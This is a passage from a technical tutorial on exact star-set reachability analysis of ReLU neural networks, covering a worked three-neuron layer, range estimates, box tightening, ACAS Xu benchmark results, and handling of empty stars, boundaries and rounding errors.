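The next table shows which inputs lead to each star and what the layer turns them into. The corners in the second column are values of (α₁, α₂), which in this example are also inputs.

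| Star | Corners of the input region | Area | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | (0.5, −0.5), (1, −1), (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | Quadrilateral with corners (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 0.5), (2, 0, 0.5), (1, 0, 0) |
| 110 | (0, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | Triangle with corners (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) |
| 101 | (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) | 0.125 | Triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0.5), (1.5, 0, 0) |
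| 100 | (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1), (−1, 1) | 0.875 | Segment from (0, 0, 0) to (1.5, 0, 0) |
| 011 | (0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −1), (1, −1) | 0.125 | Triangle with corners (0, 1, 0), (0, 1.5, 0), (0, 2, 0.5) |
| 010 | (0, 0), (−1, −1), (0.5, −1), (0.5, −0.5) | 0.875 | Segment from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 1.5, 0) |
| 000 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 1 | The point (0, 0, 0) |

Star 000 has the largest input region and the smallest output set, the single point (0, 0, 0). Its input region is a triangle of area 1, a quarter of the square, where all three neurons are off. The star's basis matrix is all zeros, but its predicate still describes this triangle. A program must not treat the star as empty, because (0, 0, 0) is a real output of the layer.

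Stars 100, 010 and 000 add nothing to the reachable set, because the other four stars (111, 110, 101 and 011) already cover it. The segment of star 100 runs along an edge of star 110 as far as (1, 0, 0) and then along an edge of star 101. The segment of star 010 likewise lies on edges of stars 110 and 011, and star 000 is a single point, a corner of star 110. Guidotti and colleagues note that their tool doesn't try to merge stars, so it would keep all seven.

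Stars 100, 010 and 000 are worth keeping because without them, the list would still contain every output but would no longer show all the inputs that lead to those outputs. Their regions have a total area of 2.75, about 69% of the square. If (0, 0, 0) were an unacceptable output, tracing it back through star 110 would give only the input (0, 0) and leave out the whole triangle on the left.

### One affine map on each region

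Within each region, the layer is an affine map. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves for whole networks that every activation pattern that some input produces has a matrix A and a vector a such that the network computes Ax + a for all inputs with that pattern. In this example, α = x, so A and a are the output star's V and c.

For the input (0.6, 0.8), the pre-activations are (1.4, −0.2, 0.1), so the pattern is 101. Star 101 has centre (0, 0, −0.5) and rows (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which give the output (1.4, 0, 0.1). Applying the ReLU directly gives the same output. If the input star had a different centre c₀ and basis matrix V₀, the output star would have centre Ac₀ + a and basis matrix AV₀.

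An output star uses the same α as its inputs, so a program can also compute exactly with expressions that combine outputs and inputs. On star 111, the third output is y₃ = α₁ − 0.5 and the first input is x₁ = α₁, so y₃ − x₁ is always −0.5. A program that kept only the ranges of y₃ (0 to 0.5) and x₁ (0.5 to 1) could only bound the difference between −1 and 0.

In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran and colleagues (2019) rely on this for a network that brakes a car. The car's next state depends on its current distance and speed and on the network's output. They combine each output star only with the states that lead to it, those whose α satisfies the star's predicate. When the car's motion follows a linear equation, the set of next states is also exact.

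### Checking the areas

The same link between predicates and inputs provides a check on the whole computation. Every input has an activation pattern, so the seven regions together must cover the square. Two regions can overlap only where some pre-activation is zero, and here that happens only along lines, which have no area. The areas must therefore add up to the area of the square, which is 4:

1 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.125 + 0.875 + 0.125 + 0.875 = 4.

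The areas have to be measured on the predicates rather than the outputs, because the layer can stretch or flatten a region. For star 110, it maps a triangle of area 0.25 to one of area 0.5, and for star 000, it maps a region of area 1 to a point.

A sum below 4 means the program has lost some inputs, for example by discarding a star that wasn't empty. A sum above 4 means some inputs are in more than one region. Suppose that, at the first split only, the program zeroes the row before building the constraint for the negative piece. The star with neuron 1 off then keeps the whole square, with area 4, while the other star has area 2. Later splits divide these areas without changing their total, so the final sum is 6.

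The stars' areas can sum to 4 even when the program has a mistake. If the program zeroes column 1 of V instead of row 1 at the first split, the star with neuron 1 off gets a basis matrix with rows (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). The next split then cuts that star along the wrong line, and neuron 3 appears to be off on both parts. The program produces six stars instead of seven, but their areas still sum to 4 because cutting a region along any line preserves its total area.

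Comparing outputs exposes this mistake. For the input (0.6, −0.8), the correct output is (0, 1.4, 0.1), but the faulty star gives (−0.8, 0.8, 0).

Polytope volumes are hard to compute when there are many predicate variables, but one can instead draw points uniformly from the input box and count how many of the output predicates each point satisfies. Each point should satisfy exactly one, unless it lies on a boundary. In this example, about 25% of the points should land in the region of star 000, 21.9% in each of 100 and 010, 18.8% in 111, 6.3% in 110, and 3.1% in each of 101 and 011.

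## Finding out which neurons need a split

In the three-neuron example, we could read each pre-activation's range off a drawing of the square. A program must compute these ranges for every neuron on every star, which takes most of its running time. In *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024) identify the linear programs (LPs) that bound the neurons as the bottleneck of exact computation. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues timed each type of layer in VGG19, a large image classifier. The convolutional and fully connected layers finished quickly, while the ReLU and max-pooling layers, which need LPs, took most of the time.

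Most of these LPs check neurons that turn out to be stable. In seven ACAS Xu runs without any shortcuts, Bak and colleagues found that only 2 to 7% of the LPs were necessary because the neuron's input could take both signs. A program can therefore save time by first estimating the input's range with a quicker method and solving an LP only if the estimated range includes both signs.

### Estimating a range from a box

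Suppose each predicate variable αⱼ lies between two known numbers, Lⱼ and Uⱼ. (The capitals distinguish these from l and u, the bounds on a neuron.) Together the intervals form a box that contains every α the predicate allows. Neuron i's pre-activation is cᵢ + Σⱼ Vᵢⱼαⱼ, and inside a box each variable can move independently of the others. The largest possible sum is therefore the sum of the largest possible terms, and likewise for the smallest:

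upper estimate = cᵢ + Σⱼ max(VᵢⱼLⱼ, VᵢⱼUⱼ)

lower estimate = cᵢ + Σⱼ min(VᵢⱼLⱼ, VᵢⱼUⱼ).

The formulas need max and min because a negative Vᵢⱼ makes its term largest at Lⱼ. In the earlier two-neuron star, x₂ = α₁ − α₂ and both variables range from −1 to 1, so the upper estimate is 1 + 1 = 2 and the lower estimate is −2. Code that always uses Uⱼ for the upper estimate and Lⱼ for the lower one gets 0 for both. It then treats the neuron as stable and either leaves negative values unchanged or sets positive ones to zero.

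For ACAS Xu, each estimate takes five products and a sum. A program can estimate a whole layer at once. Let V⁺ be V with its negative entries replaced by zero, and V⁻ be V with its positive entries replaced by zero. The upper estimates for all neurons are c + V⁺U + V⁻L, and the lower estimates are c + V⁺L + V⁻U.

These estimates are the exact ranges of a larger set, which has the star's centre and basis matrix but lets α take any value in the box. Such a set, an affine image of a box, is a zonotope. The usual definition has every variable range from −1 to 1, and Bak and colleagues call the version with arbitrary bounds an offset zonotope. Because it shares c and V with the star, a program only has to store 2m extra numbers. Affine maps and projections to zero change c and V but leave the box as it is. (The formula that Bak and colleagues print for the zonotope's extreme point has a misprint.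 It adds entries of the direction vector where it should add basis vectors.)

A split adds a constraint to the predicate, so the star is generally no longer an affine image of a box. The simplest option is to leave the box unchanged. This is sound because a split only removes values of α, so the old box still contains the predicate. If the upper estimate is at most 0, the neuron is off on the whole star. The estimated range can only err by being too wide, and then the program falls back on an LP. In the three-neuron example, the original box gives z₃ a range of −1.5 to 0.5 on star 00, although its true maximum there is −0.5.

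For a box-shaped input set, the first L and U come directly from the problem. For any other bounded input set, solving 2m linear programs once at the start gives them. If the input set is unbounded, Uⱼ can be infinite. When Vᵢⱼ is zero, floating-point arithmetic then evaluates their product as "not a number", and every ordered comparison with that value is false. A test such as l < 0 < u therefore fails, and the code may skip a necessary split. Treating zero entries separately avoids this.

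The estimate matters most when a layer has many neurons. Tran and colleagues consider a set of images with 224 × 224 × 32 values each. Assuming that one LP takes 0.01 seconds, they calculate that finding the exact range of every value would take about 10 hours. Their method instead estimates all the ranges from the bounds on α and computes exact ranges only where a split is still possible. NNV has since also adopted this zonotope prefilter for fully connected networks, storing an outer zonotope with each star.

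### Tightening the box with one constraint

If the box never changes, the estimates get worse as the star shrinks inside it. A program can therefore try to shrink the box after a split. Bak and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The first needs no LP and uses only the old box and the constraint that the split just added.

Write the new constraint as fα ≤ g. For the piece with neuron i on, f = −rᵢ and g = cᵢ. For the piece with neuron i off, f = rᵢ and g = −cᵢ. The method has four steps:

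1. Find the corner v of the box where fα is smallest, by taking vⱼ = Lⱼ if fⱼ ≥ 0 and vⱼ = Uⱼ otherwise.
2. Compute s = g − fv. If s is negative, no point of the box satisfies the constraint, so the piece is empty.
3. For each j with fⱼ > 0, replace Uⱼ with Lⱼ + s/fⱼ if that is smaller.
4. For each j with fⱼ < 0, replace Lⱼ with Uⱼ − s/|fⱼ| if that is larger.

A variable with fⱼ = 0 keeps its bounds. The steps are correct because αⱼ can move at most s/|fⱼ| away from vⱼ. The constraint has the most slack, s, at v. Each unit that αⱼ moves away from vⱼ reduces the slack by |fⱼ|, and moving the other variables away from their values in v never increases it. One pass is enough because steps 3 and 4 never change a bound that appears in v.

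The positive piece of the two-neuron star has the constraint −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1. The corner v is (1, 1), where the left side equals −2, so s = 1. Neither variable can be more than 1 below its upper bound, so the box shrinks from [−1, 1]² to [0, 1]². The estimate for x₂ = α₁ − α₂ narrows from [−2, 2] to [−1, 1], which is the exact range of x₂ on this triangular piece.

Often the box does not shrink at all. The range of αⱼ gets shorter only if s < |fⱼ|(Uⱼ − Lⱼ). When the cut passes through the middle of the box, s is half the sum of these products over all the variables. A variable's range then shrinks only if its product exceeds all the others combined, which can be true of at most one variable. With five variables whose products are similar, such a cut leaves the box unchanged.

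Star 00 of the three-neuron example has the same problem in two dimensions. Its constraints are α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0, whose boundaries both pass through the centre of the square. For the first constraint, v = (−1, −1) and s = 2, so each variable can move by 2, the full width of the square. The same holds for the second, with v = (−1, 1). The box remains [−1, 1]², and the estimate for z₃ still reaches 0.5.

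### Tightening the box with linear programs

The second way is to minimize and maximize each predicate variable subject to all the constraints, which takes 2m linear programs and gives the smallest box that contains the predicate. On star 00, where α₁ is at most 0, the new box is −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The upper estimate for z₃ = α₁ − 0.5 falls to −0.5, so neuron 3 needs no split on this star, and no further LP is needed to show it.

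A tighter box improves the estimates for every later neuron in the layer and for every later layer, because the box bounds α, which keeps the same meaning throughout the network. Without this benefit, solving four LPs to avoid one or two would not be worthwhile.

Even the smallest box can give a loose estimate. Another neuron with pre-activation α₁ − α₂ − 0.5 would be off everywhere on star 00, since α₁ − α₂ is at most 0 there. But the new box includes the point α₁ = 0, α₂ = −1, so the upper estimate is 0.5 and the program would still need an LP.

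In their 2024 paper, Bak and colleagues avoid re-solving LPs whose solutions can't have changed. For every bound of the box, the program stores a point of the predicate that attains it. After a split, it checks whether each stored point satisfies the new constraint. If the point does, the bound is still exact; otherwise, the program solves an LP to find a new bound and a new point.

For example, while computing star 00, the program could store (1, −1) for the maximum of α₁, (−1, 0) for its minimum, (−1, 1) for the maximum of α₂ and (−1, −1) for its minimum. All four points satisfy the first constraint. The second constraint excludes only (1, −1), so the program solves a single LP, which gives 0 as the new maximum of α₁.

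### Exact bounds from linear programs

If the estimate still includes both signs, the program has to consult the predicate itself. Two LPs minimize and maximize rᵢα subject to Cα ≤ d, and adding cᵢ gives the neuron's exact bounds. If the minimum turns out to be at least 0, the neuron is on everywhere and the second LP is unnecessary. (Solvers return these values only to within a tolerance, so bounds very close to zero need care.)

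A program can also use LPs to check a neuron by making two copies of the star, adding xᵢ ≥ 0 to one and xᵢ ≤ 0 to the other, and testing each for emptiness. Bak and colleagues found that computing both bounds of xᵢ was faster. Testing for emptiness takes less work than finding an optimum, but the program has to copy and extend the star at every neuron, including those that turn out to be stable.

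A program that stores the corners of a set can test the sign of xᵢ without LPs by checking its value at each corner, because a linear expression takes its largest and smallest values at corners. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* tests for splits this way, storing each set's corners together with its edges and higher-dimensional faces. But the number of corners grows quickly, and a box with 20 varying inputs has more than a million.

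### Carrying a point of the star

Two LPs are rarely necessary if the program stores a point x̂ of the star. If x̂ᵢ is positive, the neuron's maximum must be positive too, so the program only needs one LP to find the minimum. If the minimum is at least 0, the neuron is on everywhere, and if it is negative, the star has to split. When x̂ᵢ is negative, the program finds the maximum instead. It might need both LPs only when x̂ᵢ is exactly 0.

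If the input set is a box, the first point can be its centre. For other input sets, it can be any point that an LP finds in the set. Bak and colleagues apply each affine map and projection to the point along with the star. A program can instead store the point's α, which never changes, and compute cᵢ + rᵢα when needed.

After a split, each piece needs its own point, and the program already has both. The old point lies in the piece that matches its sign. The LP that revealed the other sign also returned the point where it found the extreme value, and that point lies in the other piece.

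Giving the same point to both pieces is an easy mistake, and it leaves one piece with a point outside its star. The program still correctly identifies neurons with only one sign, provided it relies on the LP's bound for that conclusion. But the false point may make it seem that a neuron can take a sign it cannot take on that star, so the program makes an unnecessary split and creates an empty piece. The mistake is hard to notice because the reachable set stays correct and only the computation slows down.

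In the three-neuron example, testing each neuron on each current star with two LPs took 14 LPs in total. Suppose the program instead stores a point from each star, starting with α = (0.6, 0.2), where the pre-activations are (0.8, 0.4, 0.1). Because z₁ is positive at this point, the program needs only one LP to test neuron 1. That LP minimizes z₁ and finds −2 at (−1, −1), so the neuron needs a split. The star with neuron 1 on keeps the old point, and the star with neuron 1 off gets (−1, −1).

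At neuron 2, the first star needs one LP. The second needs two, because z₂ is 0 at (−1, −1). All four stars then have points where z₃ is non-zero, so neuron 3 takes one LP on each. The three neurons take 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 LPs in total.

The centre of the square is a worse starting point. Both z₁ and z₂ are 0 there, so neuron 1 needs two LPs. Their solutions are the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), where z₂ is again 0, so neuron 2 needs two LPs on each star. The total rises to 10. A random starting point inside the box would almost never give an exact zero in the first layer.

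Carrying more points could save more LPs. If a neuron's input is positive at one point of the star and negative at another, the star has to split, and no LP is needed to establish this. The two points also provide one point for each piece. In 2024, Bak and colleagues suggested tracking such points as future work. In the example, carrying both (0.6, 0.2) and (−1, −1) would show immediately that neuron 1 needs a split, since z₁ is 0.8 at the first point and −2 at the second.

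### When to compute the bounds

As the three-neuron example showed, a program can run these tests once at the start of the layer or on each star when it reaches a neuron. Bak and colleagues combine the two in a scheme they call Eager. It bounds every neuron right after the affine map. After each split, it recomputes bounds for the remaining neurons on both pieces, skipping those already known to be stable.

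Each piece is a subset of the star it was split from, so every neuron that was stable on that star keeps its sign on the piece. An unstable neuron may have become stable, so the program computes its bounds again.

Whether testing neurons early reduces the work depends on how many of them are stable. In the three-neuron example, bounding each neuron only when it is reached takes 7 tests. Eager takes 11, because it tests all three neurons on the first star, neurons 2 and 3 on each of the next two stars, and neuron 3 on each of the next four. Testing early only adds work here, since all three neurons are unstable on the first star.

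Suppose the layer had a fourth neuron that was stable on the whole star, but whose box estimate included both signs. Eager would test it once, at the start, while a program that waited until it reached neuron 4 would test it on all seven stars. Most neurons in the ACAS Xu runs are stable on most stars, so Eager should usually need fewer tests there. Its other drawback is memory use, because each star needs its own list of bounds, which the program copies at every split.

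The next layer's weights produce new pre-activations, so the neuron bounds no longer apply there, but the box on α and the star's point carry over.

### What each method saves

Bak and colleagues compared these choices in 2020 on 180 ACAS Xu instances (properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks), with a limit of 10 minutes per instance on a laptop with a six-core processor. Their first version tested two copies of the star for emptiness and explored one path through the network to its end before returning to the others. They then changed the bounding method step by step.

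The table gives the times in seconds for two instances on network 1-1, and the number of instances that finished within the limit. Each of the last two rows is the Eager version with one way of tightening the box added.

| Version | Bounding method | Property 3 | Property 1 | Instances finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Two copies, tested for emptiness | 526 | over 600 | 124 |
| Bounds | Two LPs per neuron | 232 | 399 | 131 |
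| Sim | Carried point, then one LP if possible | 116 | 166 | 147 |
| Zono-Bounds | Box estimate, then two LPs | 125 | 359 | 131 |
| Zono-Sim | Box estimate, then carried point | 80 | 159 | 147 |
| Eager | Zono-Sim, with the whole layer bounded early | 58 | 129 | 152 |
| Contract-LP | Eager, with the box tightened by LPs | 103 | 65 | 157 |
| Contract-Simple | Eager, with the box tightened by one constraint | 58 | 50 | 166 |

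Computing bounds instead of testing copies cut the time for property 3 by more than half. Carrying a point halved it again, as expected, because it usually replaces two LPs with one. Every version finished all 90 instances of properties 3 and 4, so the differences in the last column come entirely from properties 1 and 2.

Tightening the box with LPs cut the time for property 1 from 129 to 65 seconds but raised the time for property 3 from 58 to 103 seconds. The added work is similar in both cases, since each new piece needs up to ten LPs for its five predicate variables, but the benefit depends on how loose the old box had become.

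The rows for Bounds and Zono-Bounds show how useful the original box was. On property 3, adding the box estimate cut the time from 232 to 125 seconds, so the estimate determined many signs without any tightening. On property 1, it only cut the time from 399 to 359 seconds. Property 1 concerns a distant, slow intruder and lets both angles take any value. After many splits, a star probably covers only a small part of that wide input box, and estimates from the whole box nearly always include zero. A tighter box then avoids enough later LPs to make up for the ten needed to compute it. On property 3, the original box left fewer LPs to avoid.

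The one-constraint method takes a few arithmetic operations per split, so it adds little running time even when it doesn't help. With it, property 3 still took 58 seconds and property 1 dropped to 50 seconds. It was faster than LP tightening even where the LPs had helped, which makes it the sensible default for networks like these.

The figures come from one family of small networks with five inputs, and Bak and colleagues acknowledge the risk of tuning their method to the benchmark. They expect both kinds of tightening to take longer with more inputs, especially the kind that solves two LPs per input. Each change was also measured with the earlier ones in place, so the gain from Eager, for instance, might differ without the box estimate.

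### Shapes tighter than a box

Running times also depend on the solver and the code, so in 2024 Bak and colleagues counted LPs instead. They also tried replacing the box with tighter shapes. A hexatope limits the differences between pairs of predicate variables, with constraints such as α₁ − α₂ ≤ 3, and an octatope also limits their sums. The two splits that produced star 00 added one constraint on a sum and one on a difference, so an octatope could represent that star exactly and would show whether neuron 3 needs a split.

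These are their counts for property 3 on network 1-6:

| Estimate before the LP | LPs to bound neurons | LPs to tighten the shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91,762 | 0 | 91,762 |
| Box, never tightened | 11,152 | 0 | 11,152 |
| Box, tightened by LPs | 3,382 | 12,765 | 16,147 |
| Hexatope | 2,635 | 38,400 | 41,035 |
| Octatope | 2,571 | 115,200 | 117,771 |

The untightened box removes 88% of the LPs. Tightening it removes another 7,770 but requires solving 12,765. Tightening took more LPs than it removed in all seven runs, which covered properties 3 and 4. This agrees with the slowdown in the 2020 times for property 3.

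Even a perfect estimate would leave 1,886 LPs for neurons that really are unstable. With the tightened box, the number of LPs is already within a factor of two of that minimum, and the octatope brings it only slightly closer. But an octatope has many more constraints than a box, and each may need an LP after a split, so it would need a much faster way of tightening to be useful here.

Bak and colleagues also hoped to compute ranges over an octatope faster. This problem reduces to minimum-cost flow, the problem of sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost, for which specialized algorithms exist. In their test, however, a Python flow routine took about 1.9 milliseconds per call, while Gurobi, a commercial LP solver, took 0.17 milliseconds on the same constraints. The flow routine also failed on about 0.65% of calls because of numerical problems.

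### Recent work on faster bounds

Newer tools mostly add other estimates that avoid LPs. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, nnenum supplemented its zonotopes with a method that gives each neuron one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. It also added the option of using Gurobi instead of the free solver GLPK.

Another approach is to solve fewer LPs and accept looser bounds. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* describes NNV's relaxed star method, which has a parameter that sets how many bounds come from LPs rather than estimates. StarV, by Tran and colleagues, also offers both LP bounds and estimated ranges. In their tests on recurrent networks, StarV proved the most cases robust with LP bounds, and the fewest when it combined estimated ranges with a reduced number of predicate variables.

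Both of these are over-approximate methods, where a loose bound enlarges the output set and can make a proof fail. In exact splitting, a loose bound only causes unnecessary splits.

The time needed to solve LPs still limits newer kinds of star. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) use stars for networks whose weights and inputs are both uncertain. Each uncertain weight can add a direction in which the star varies. They report that perturbing wide layers, or several layers, makes the LPs in later layers take longer.

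Graphics processors (GPUs) speed up estimates more easily than LPs. The box estimate consists of matrix products, so a GPU can compute it for a whole layer and for many stars together. An LP solver takes a sequence of steps that differs from one star to the next. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes a verifier built entirely from matrix operations on batches of sets. The verifier over-approximates each layer and repeatedly narrows the input set around the inputs that might be unsafe, so it does not return the exact reachable set.

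The problem of using split constraints without solving LPs also arises in tools that don't use stars. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds through the network on a GPU. It includes the constraints from its splits in those bounds and improves the bounds by gradient ascent, adjusting their parameters in small steps. In the same competition, nnenum ran on a machine without a GPU.

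## Empty pieces, shared boundaries and rounding errors

The one-neuron step is exact in theory, but a program that implements it can still return stars with no points, return the same points many times, or lose points to rounding. Extra stars only waste time, but losing a star is worse because it may contain the only output that violates the safety requirement.

### Empty stars

Empty stars appear when a program splits a star using bounds from an ancestor, the larger star it came from. Star 001 in the worked layer arose this way. To avoid them, the program can recompute the bounds before each split or test both pieces for emptiness afterwards.

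Recomputing the exact bounds on the current star makes the emptiness test unnecessary. If the bounds satisfy l < 0 < u, the points that attain them lie in different pieces, so neither piece is empty.

Testing for empty pieces after a split takes about as many LPs as testing before it, since both methods can skip the neurons that were stable on the ancestor. Testing afterwards was slower when Bak and colleagues compared their Copy and Bounds versions.

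If a test shows that one piece is empty, the program should leave out the new constraint and return the original star, projected if the neuron is off. The neuron is stable, so the constraint excludes nothing and would only lengthen later LPs.

As printed, the 2019 algorithm by Tran and colleagues does not check whether a star is empty. In the NNV documentation, VeriVITAL lists pruning infeasible branches with LPs as one way to limit the number of stars.

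If an empty star reaches the next layer, the solver returns "infeasible" instead of a bound for the first LP on that star. A program that checks this status can drop the star after one wasted LP. Otherwise, it may read a leftover zero as the bound, treat every neuron as stable and carry the star to the end of the network. In ACAS Xu, this wastes up to 100 LPs per layer.

Splitting on box estimates alone is worse. The box around an empty predicate usually isn't empty, so a neuron's estimated range can include both positive and negative values. The program then splits the empty star into two empty stars, and after ten such neurons there are 1,024 of them. The verdict stays correct because the final safety test on each one is also infeasible. The symptoms are a long running time and a list of stars that no sampled input lands in.

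Infeasible LPs can also be slow to process. According to the documentation of JuMP, an optimization library for the Julia language, GLPK responds to an infeasible problem by searching for a certificate, a proof that no solution exists. This search can take a lot of computation, which is wasted if the program doesn't use the certificate. Bak's *nnenum* solves its LPs with GLPK, and NNV's *LP Solvers & Configuration* lists GLPK, Gurobi and MATLAB's linprog as the three options.

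### Points on the boundary

Papers often define the negative piece by the strict inequality xᵢ < 0, but LP solvers only accept "≤", because an LP with a strict inequality may have no optimal value. For example, there is no largest number below zero. Code written from a strict definition therefore includes the boundary xᵢ = 0 in both pieces. The 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues uses "<" in its text and "≤" in its figure.

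The overlap is harmless for ReLU because the function is continuous, so both pieces give a boundary point the same output. In *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR*, Link (2025) uses closed inequalities on both sides and remarks that the choice of side for zero is arbitrary.

But the overlap can create flat pieces, which consist only of boundary points. Suppose the worked layer had another neuron with pre-activation z₄ = α₁, and the program processed it right after neuron 2. On star 11, the right-hand triangle, z₄ runs from 0 to 1. On star 00, the left-hand triangle, it runs from −1 to 0. Neither star needs a split, so a program that checks bounds splits only stars 10 and 01, which makes six stars.

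A program that tests two copies for emptiness gets eight stars. The constraint α₁ ≤ 0 holds on star 11 only at the origin, so the program splits off a star that contains a single input. The same happens on star 00.

A pre-activation that is zero on a whole star is a bigger problem. For example, star 000 outputs only the point (0, 0, 0). If the next layer has no biases, all its pre-activations are zero there, and both copies pass every feasibility test. Ten neurons then produce 1,024 identical stars. Checking l ≥ 0 first prevents this, unless rounding turns the bounds into something like −10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷.

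One LP can distinguish flat stars from the others. Let Cⱼ be row j of C and ‖Cⱼ‖ its length, and maximize t subject to

Cⱼα + ‖Cⱼ‖t ≤ dⱼ for every j.

If the best t is positive, it is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the predicate. If it is zero, the star is flat, and if it is negative, the star is empty.

With ReLU, a program can drop flat stars, because neighbouring stars contain the same outputs. This is safe only if the input set isn't flat. ACAS Xu's property φ₄ fixes the intruder's relative heading at zero, so one predicate variable has a range of zero width. Every star is then flat, and the program would drop them all. To avoid this, the program can move the fixed value into the centre and remove its variable before it starts.

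### The unit step is different

The unit step jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so its two formulas give different values on the boundary. If xᵢ runs from −1 to 0, the upper piece is flat, but the step does output 1 there, so dropping the piece loses that output. If xᵢ runs from 0 to 1, a closed lower piece adds a spurious output of 0.

Bounds prevent both mistakes. The lower piece exists only if l < 0, and the upper piece exists if u ≥ 0. Link treats an upper bound exactly at the step as a case of its own. (The first two rows of Link's table for the unit step have the two output values swapped, so code copied from it would give a star above the step the lower value.)

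Even when the lower piece exists, its closed boundary can add outputs that the network approaches but never reaches. A solver that accepts strict inequalities, such as Z3, can exclude them. Excluding them may matter for a controller like the thermostat that Antal and colleagues verify, where a unit step switches the heater between 0 and 15.

### Redundant constraints

Each split adds a row to C, and the method never removes one. With hard tanh and hard sigmoid, the number of constraints can grow twice as fast as with ReLU, because the middle piece needs two. Link gives a limit of p + 2N constraints after N neurons for a star that starts with p.

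A new constraint is never redundant at first, because a split with l < 0 < u removes points from each piece. Constraints from later splits can make it redundant. To test row j of Cα ≤ d, a program maximizes Cⱼα subject to the other rows. If the maximum is at most dⱼ, row j can be removed. Loosening row j's bound to dⱼ + 1 during the test, instead of leaving the row out, keeps the LP bounded.

An ACAS Xu star can have up to 310 constraints, so testing all of them for redundancy could take 310 LPs, enough to find both bounds of 155 neurons. A constraint that is redundant on a star is also redundant on all its pieces, so it doesn't need to be tested again after the next split. Bak and colleagues didn't include constraint removal among the optimizations they timed, so it is unclear whether it would save time on these networks.

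The program must remove redundant constraints one at a time. If the list contains both α₁ ≤ 1 and 2α₁ ≤ 2, each makes the other redundant. A program that marks both and then deletes them enlarges the star, and the added points can produce spurious outputs.

The box on α gives a faster test that needs no LP. If Cⱼα is strictly less than dⱼ everywhere in the box, no point of the star lies on the boundary of row j, and removing that row leaves a non-empty star unchanged. If removing it let in a new point, the straight line from an old point to the new one would have to leave the star through row j's boundary, where the star has no points. The same argument covers several rows at once, so the program can delete every row that passes the test.

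The inequality has to be strict. With "≤", the check could remove the row α₁ ≤ 1 because the box's upper limit is 1, even though that limit may come from the same row.

Three of star 111's seven rows are redundant: α₁ ≥ −1, α₂ ≥ −1 and α₂ ≤ 1. Its tightest box is 0.5 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The box test removes only α₁ ≥ −1, because the star touches the boundaries of the other two at its corners (1, −1) and (1, 1). Removing those two rows would require solving LPs.

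### Exact only in real arithmetic

The proofs of exactness assume real numbers, but LP solvers normally use floating-point numbers with about 16 significant digits. They also treat a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by less than a tolerance, often around 10⁻⁶.

Bak and colleagues say that they did not consider rounding errors, mostly because they had no LP solver that was both fast and rounded outward. Rounding outward means rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed range always contains the true one. They add that Reluplex, its successor Marabou and NNV also rely on numeric LP solving, whereas some verifiers that propagate intervals or zonotopes account for rounding errors.

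Splitting a star in floating point loses no inputs if both pieces use the same rounded values of row i and cᵢ, with opposite signs. Rounding errors in these values shift the cut slightly, but every α still satisfies at least one of the two constraints. A program that computes or rescales the two constraints separately can leave a gap between the pieces.

Errors in the LP results are more dangerous. If a neuron's true minimum is −10⁻⁸ and the solver returns 0, the program leaves the star unchanged and lets slightly negative outputs through. Later weights can magnify the error. If 50 neurons are each off by δ and no weight exceeds 1 in size, a pre-activation in the next layer can be off by 50δ, and one in the layer after that by 2,500δ. A proof cannot rely on these errors partly cancelling, though they usually would.

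The effect of a tolerance also depends on how a constraint is scaled. The constraint 10⁻⁸α₁ ≤ −10⁻⁸ means α₁ ≤ −1. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, a solver that doesn't rescale the row accepts any α₁ up to 9, so the constraint has no effect on a variable between −1 and 1. Dividing each row and its entry in d by the row's Euclidean length makes the tolerance correspond to the same distance for every constraint.

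Verifiers that give the whole network to a mixed-integer solver can have larger errors of this kind. They represent each neuron's state by a variable s that should be 0 or 1, and use a constraint such as y ≤ Ms, with a large constant M, to force the output y to zero when the neuron is off. Many solvers accept s = 0.00001 as zero, so if M is a million, a neuron that the solver treats as off can output 10. Exact splitting has no such variable, because each star fixes the state of every neuron.

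Losing a star is worse than keeping an unnecessary one, so a program should split in unclear cases. It can treat a neuron as on only if l exceeds a small positive margin, as off only if u is below the corresponding negative margin, and split otherwise. It should discard a star only if the constraints conflict by more than the solver's tolerance. These rules leave some extra flat or empty stars. The margins make wrong decisions less likely, but can't rule them out unless the program also has a bound on the size of the rounding errors.

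GLPK reports the largest absolute error in a solution's constraints and grades the solution's quality as high, medium, low or wrong, according to the documentation of PyGLPK, a Python interface to the solver. A program could re-solve an LP by a slower method whenever the grade isn't high.

### Bounds that survive rounding

An ordinary solver's result can also lead to a rigorous bound. Suppose we need an upper bound on rα over the star, where r is a row of V. Let y be a list of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. Multiplying each row of Cα ≤ d by its multiplier and adding the results gives yCα ≤ yd. If yC = r, then yd is an upper bound on rα.

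LP solvers compute such multipliers along with the solution, where they are called dual values. Because of rounding, yC usually misses r by a small error e = r − yC. The box on α limits the effect of this error:

rα ≤ yd + Σⱼ max(eⱼLⱼ, eⱼUⱼ).

This holds for any non-negative y, even if the solver computed it inaccurately. The program only has to evaluate the right-hand side with upward rounding, which takes little more than one matrix product.

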